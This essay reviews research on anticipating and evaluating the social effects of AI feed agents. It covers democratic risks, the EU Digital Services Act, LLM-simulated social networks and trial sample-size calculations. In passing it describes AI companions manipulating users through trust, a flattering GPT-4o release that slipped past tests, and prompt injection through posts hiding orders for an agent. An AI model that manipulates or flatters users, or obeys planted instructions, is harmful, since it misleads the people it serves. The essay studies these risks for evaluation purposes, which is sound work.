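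In the Knight Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), Lazar sets limits on anticipating AI's effects on society. He recalls confident forecasts that failed, including that personalized media would trap everyone in filter bubbles and that AI-written content would bring down democracies. The forecasters had inferred the outcome from the technology without considering the society around it. Lazar proposes staying within a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Within it, he would identify particular hazards and opportunities rather than try to predict the overall result. He thinks this is most worthwhile when progress is fast, research reaches the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still change the design.

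These limits make the method more modest but also harder to test. Lazar credits early warnings about biased machine-learning decisions with reducing the harm that followed. That may be true, but by this reasoning a warning can count as a success whether or not the harm appears. A list of hazards also doesn't show how serious each one is, so a designer who can add only two safeguards can't tell from it which two to choose.

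### Strains that agents worsen and threats they create

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Lazar apply the method to democracy in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, a Knight Institute essay from September 2025. They start with four strains that democracies already face: economic inequality, an unhealthy public sphere, the power of large companies, and elected leaders who use the law to dismantle checks on themselves. They then ask how agents would add to each. In public debate, for instance, an agent could post a falsehood and defend it with arguments and sources, whereas a simple trick exposes many of today's bots. People who can't tell whether they are talking to a human may stop taking part.

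Cuéllar and Lazar treat a threat as new if agents can automate something that only people could do before. Their main example is manipulation through friendship. Research has found that advertising changes few minds. A trusted friend has more influence, but winning the trust of a million voters used to take too much labour. AI companions could do it with little human labour, and a new owner could exploit trust built up over years. The other new threats are autonomous cyberattacks, weapons and arms races that give leaders an excuse for emergency powers, and a bureaucracy of agents that never refuses an order.

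The distinction between old problems and new threats matters most for choosing remedies. Changing the agents can solve only part of an old problem, so Cuéllar and Lazar consider rebuilding courts, public media and civic associations more urgent than any technical fix. A new threat may call for rules specific to agents, and Cuéllar and Lazar would require companion providers to prove that their products don't manipulate people. They concede that nobody yet knows whether companions will be as good at manipulation as they fear.

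Some agents fit both categories. A feed agent that hides opposing views makes an old problem worse. If the same agent also chats with its user every night and a political donor buys the company, it becomes much like the companion in their example.

### Testing the model, its users and the wider system

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) offers a scheme that evaluators could apply more directly. It borrows from safety engineering the principle that a complex system can be unsafe even when every part has been checked. It divides evaluation into three layers: the model's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its impact on wider systems such as institutions and the economy.

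Misinformation can be evaluated at three layers: the model, its users, and society. Testers do not need users to measure how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether its errors mislead anyone depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and whether the application labels its output, so researchers have to study people to find out. Public trust in shared media also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers, so studying individual users is not enough to predict whether it will fall.

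The scheme helps evaluators decide what to examine, but they can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI evaluated the first two layers before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but neither its tests nor its user trial detected the flattery.

Researchers have plenty of evidence about recommender models and their users but little about the wider system, because field experiments leave most of the network unchanged.

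### What the law makes platforms assess

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessments must cover risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being, and consider how the companies' recommender systems contribute to them. The companies must also undergo an independent audit and publish reports.

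The duty to assess risks before launch had a clear effect in 2024. That April, TikTok released TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

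The published assessments have been less useful. When the first ones appeared in late 2024, civil-society groups complained that they contained too little data to check whether safeguards worked and paid too little attention to harm from platform design. They are useful as a record of which risks a company admits and what it says it has done. But TikTok had been assessing its risks since 2023, and the Commission still objected to its design in 2026. An assessment can hardly be better than the experiments a company discloses, and the company has reasons to withhold its worst results.

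The duty also applies only once a service has 45 million users. A feed agent with 60,000 users is far below that threshold, and by the time it gets there, people's habits and the maker's business model will be hard to change.

### A platform with 500 simulated users

A simulation lets researchers change the feed for everyone at once, which field experiments can't do without a platform's consent. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform with 500 users, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They based each user's age, income, religion, party and opinions on a respondent to a large American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the program repeatedly did the following:

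1. It picked a user at random and assembled ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from others.
2. The model decided, in character, whether to repost one of them or write a post about a news headline.
3. After a repost, the model looked at the author's profile and decided whether to follow them.

Three familiar problems appeared. Averaged over five runs, about 92% of follows stayed within a party. The top tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users also attracted more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

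Larooij and Törnberg tried six reforms, in more extreme forms than a company would plausibly adopt, to see how much each could achieve at best.

| Reform | Follows across party lines | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | No improvement | Much lower | Larger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No clear change | Lower | No clear change |
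| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour empathy and reasoning | Up from 8% to 13% | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide users' profiles | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems come more from the basic structure of social media than from its algorithms. People repost what stirs them, reposts determine whom others discover and follow, and the resulting network determines what everyone sees next. But they go too far in saying that the problems arose without a recommendation algorithm, since half of the posts each user saw were popular ones from strangers. When they showed the newest posts instead, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. Popularity ranking therefore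 caused much of the concentration of followers, although it can't explain the split between the parties, which remained.

### Do simulated users predict real ones?

Törnberg later helped to show that the split came largely from how researchers had described the users. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) kept the platform fixed and removed a few sentences from the users' descriptions, such as "You hate Donald Trump" or "You are a strong Democrat". With the full descriptions, almost nobody followed anyone from the other party, and every Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean. When the researchers removed the loves and hates, party labels and past votes, cross-party follows rose close to the 21.5% that earlier research had found among American legislators on Twitter.

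Michailidis and colleagues think the cause may be that people answering surveys give a view on everything, including matters they hardly think about, and a language model then treats each answer as a constant instruction. No version of the descriptions matched all the real data. Removing the loves and hates from the descriptions made the simulated users' feelings about the parties realistic, but they still followed only their own side. By the time their follows looked realistic, their feelings were milder than those of the people surveyed.

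The six reforms in Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 study had little chance of bringing together simulated users whose descriptions included instructions to hate each other. This considerably weakens the study's conclusion about the structure of the platform. Rerunning the reforms with milder descriptions would show whether that structure matters as much as Larooij and Törnberg suggested.

Even the layout of a description can change how a model behaves in a simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which each player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or to exploit the other. Putting the same description in a different format changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, but changed another model's rate by only one point. Ye, Cao and colleagues want the strictest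 checks for simulations used to argue for a policy.

A simulation can also look realistic and still get the effect of a reform wrong. Suppose real people's warmth towards the opposing political party averages 50 out of 100 with the old feed and 52 with a new one, while simulated people average 51 with both. Each simulated figure is off by only one point, but the simulation shows no effect.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three language models with simple statistical methods, using an experiment that tested 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers about as well as the statistical methods did. But their estimates of the effects of the messages and exercises were off by about 9 points out of 100, roughly twice the error of the statistical methods.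 The models' errors were largest for what people did, partly because the models predicted a much closer link between beliefs and actions than there was. This is a serious weakness for simulating a feed, where the main outcomes are whether people post, follow or leave.

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 posts and swapped some of the posts for verified news. In a real experiment on YouTube, each extra percentage point of news in people's recommendations had raised news's share of their viewing by 1.36 points. In the simulation, each extra point raised news's share of users' likes, comments, reposts and follows by 1.33 points with two posts swapped and 1.11 with four. The match is encouraging, although the simulation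 measured engagement with posts and the experiment measured video viewing.

In the simulation, moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced about four and a half times as much engagement as adding four at random. The size of that effect is doubtful because the model reads the whole feed as one long text, and 70% of the engagement in unmodified feeds went to the first three posts. Real readers favour the top too, but Chan and colleagues found that their engagement declines much more gradually down the feed. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in three foreign-policy experiments, where simulated people responded in the right direction but not always by the right amount.

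Many of these studies used small or older models. Newer ones may do better, but GPT-5.2's sensitivity to layout suggests that this isn't guaranteed. Simulated users also have trouble producing toxic behaviour and varied content, according to research reviewed in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), so they are less useful for studying ragebait. Companies can check a simulator against their own records, as *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) did with 55 past experiments on a food-recommendation platform. For now, simulation is a reasonable way to choose which of several rankers to test on people, though it gives poor estimates of the chosen ranker's effects.

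### When the audience is made of agents

The effects of recommenders are also harder to predict if agents read their output. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that the usual measures, such as the share of recommendations that people click, assume a human audience. If an agent makes the selection, a click may reflect the agent's model more than its user. Companies and creators will then compete for agents' attention, in what Abdollahpouri and colleagues call an "agent attention economy".

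Abdollahpouri and colleagues would measure whether the agent met the user's stated conditions, how its choice compared with the alternatives, and how often the user overrode it. The override rate needs careful interpretation, because people who never override their agent may be satisfied or may have stopped checking. The researchers also want agents to record each step, since a bad choice could come from the site's data, the model, or a misreading of what the user wanted.

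A trial before launch can't fully reproduce this competition. During the trial, people write posts for human readers, but if the agent becomes popular, some will start writing for the agent. Its maker can prepare by paying people to try to trick it, as sellers tricked the shopping models in earlier tests. But paid testers will probably give up sooner than someone whose income depends on being chosen.

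### Checking a feed agent before launch

Suppose a non-profit organization has built an agent that finds posts on an open network based on what its users write. The organization should start with Lazar's questions, because the answers can change the design. The agent would keep a written account of each person's values while reading strangers' posts all day, which no earlier feed did. If people like it, they will also ask it to answer messages and buy things, so the organization should decide now whether to limit it to reading and sorting to guard against hijacking. The organization can then go through the three layers.

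| Layer | Questions | Ways to answer them |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Does it follow "friends first"? Does it favour one party when posts are equally good? Does it obey orders hidden in posts? | Sets of posts for which the testers know the right choice |
| Its users | Do they notice and correct mistakes? Are they still glad of the posts a week later? Do they feel differently about political opponents? | A randomized trial |
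| The wider network | Which creators lose readers? Do neighbours still see the same local news? What do people start to write? | Simulation for ideas, then a launch in some towns before others |

The trial has to be large enough for its main question. Say the organization wants to detect a change of 2 points in warmth towards the other party, about the effect of moving hostile posts down on X. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20, a common rule gives the number needed in each group:

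*people per group* ≈ 16 × *standard deviation*² / *change*² = 16 × 20² / 2² = 1,600

The 16 comes from two conventional standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. To meet both, the change must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance. With 1,600 people in each group, the standard error is √(2 × 20² / 1,600), or about 0.71, so a change of 2 is about 2.8 times the standard error.

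Asking everyone the same question before the trial greatly reduces the number of people it needs. If the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, they account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in them. The trial then needs only 36% as many people, or about 580 per group instead of 1,600. If a fifth of them are likely to drop out, the organization should recruit about 725 per group.

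Detecting smaller effects requires far larger trials. Even with the earlier question, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group to detect a 1-point change, and about 7,900 per group to detect the average effect in the six-month experiment on three platforms, which was 0.027 standard deviations.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If the agent made 2% of its users 20 points colder towards their opponents and left everyone else alone, the average would fall by only 0.4 points, which this trial would probably miss. If the agent badly harmed one user in 2,000, it would harm 500 in a million, but there would be about a 75% chance that none of the 580 people using it in the trial were badly harmed.

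A trial of this size would not show effects that need many users, because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Creators keep their audiences, people don't tailor their posts to the agent, and neighbours still see the same posts. Launching in some towns before others could reveal some of these effects, but people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. If 40 people per town answered the survey and the correlation between answers within a town was 0.05, the trial would need 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95 times as many people, or about 1,700 per group, spread over 43 towns. Even then, the organization couldn't see how creators across the country would respond to a national launch.

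Other dangers arise only after deployment. Attackers may start planting instructions for the agent once many people use it, the company that supplies the model may change it, and the organization may run out of money and sell the agent to an advertiser. No trial can measure what a future owner will do. The organization can still make it easier for users to leave a bad owner by letting them take their written preferences to another agent, but it has to build this in before there is a buyer who would object.
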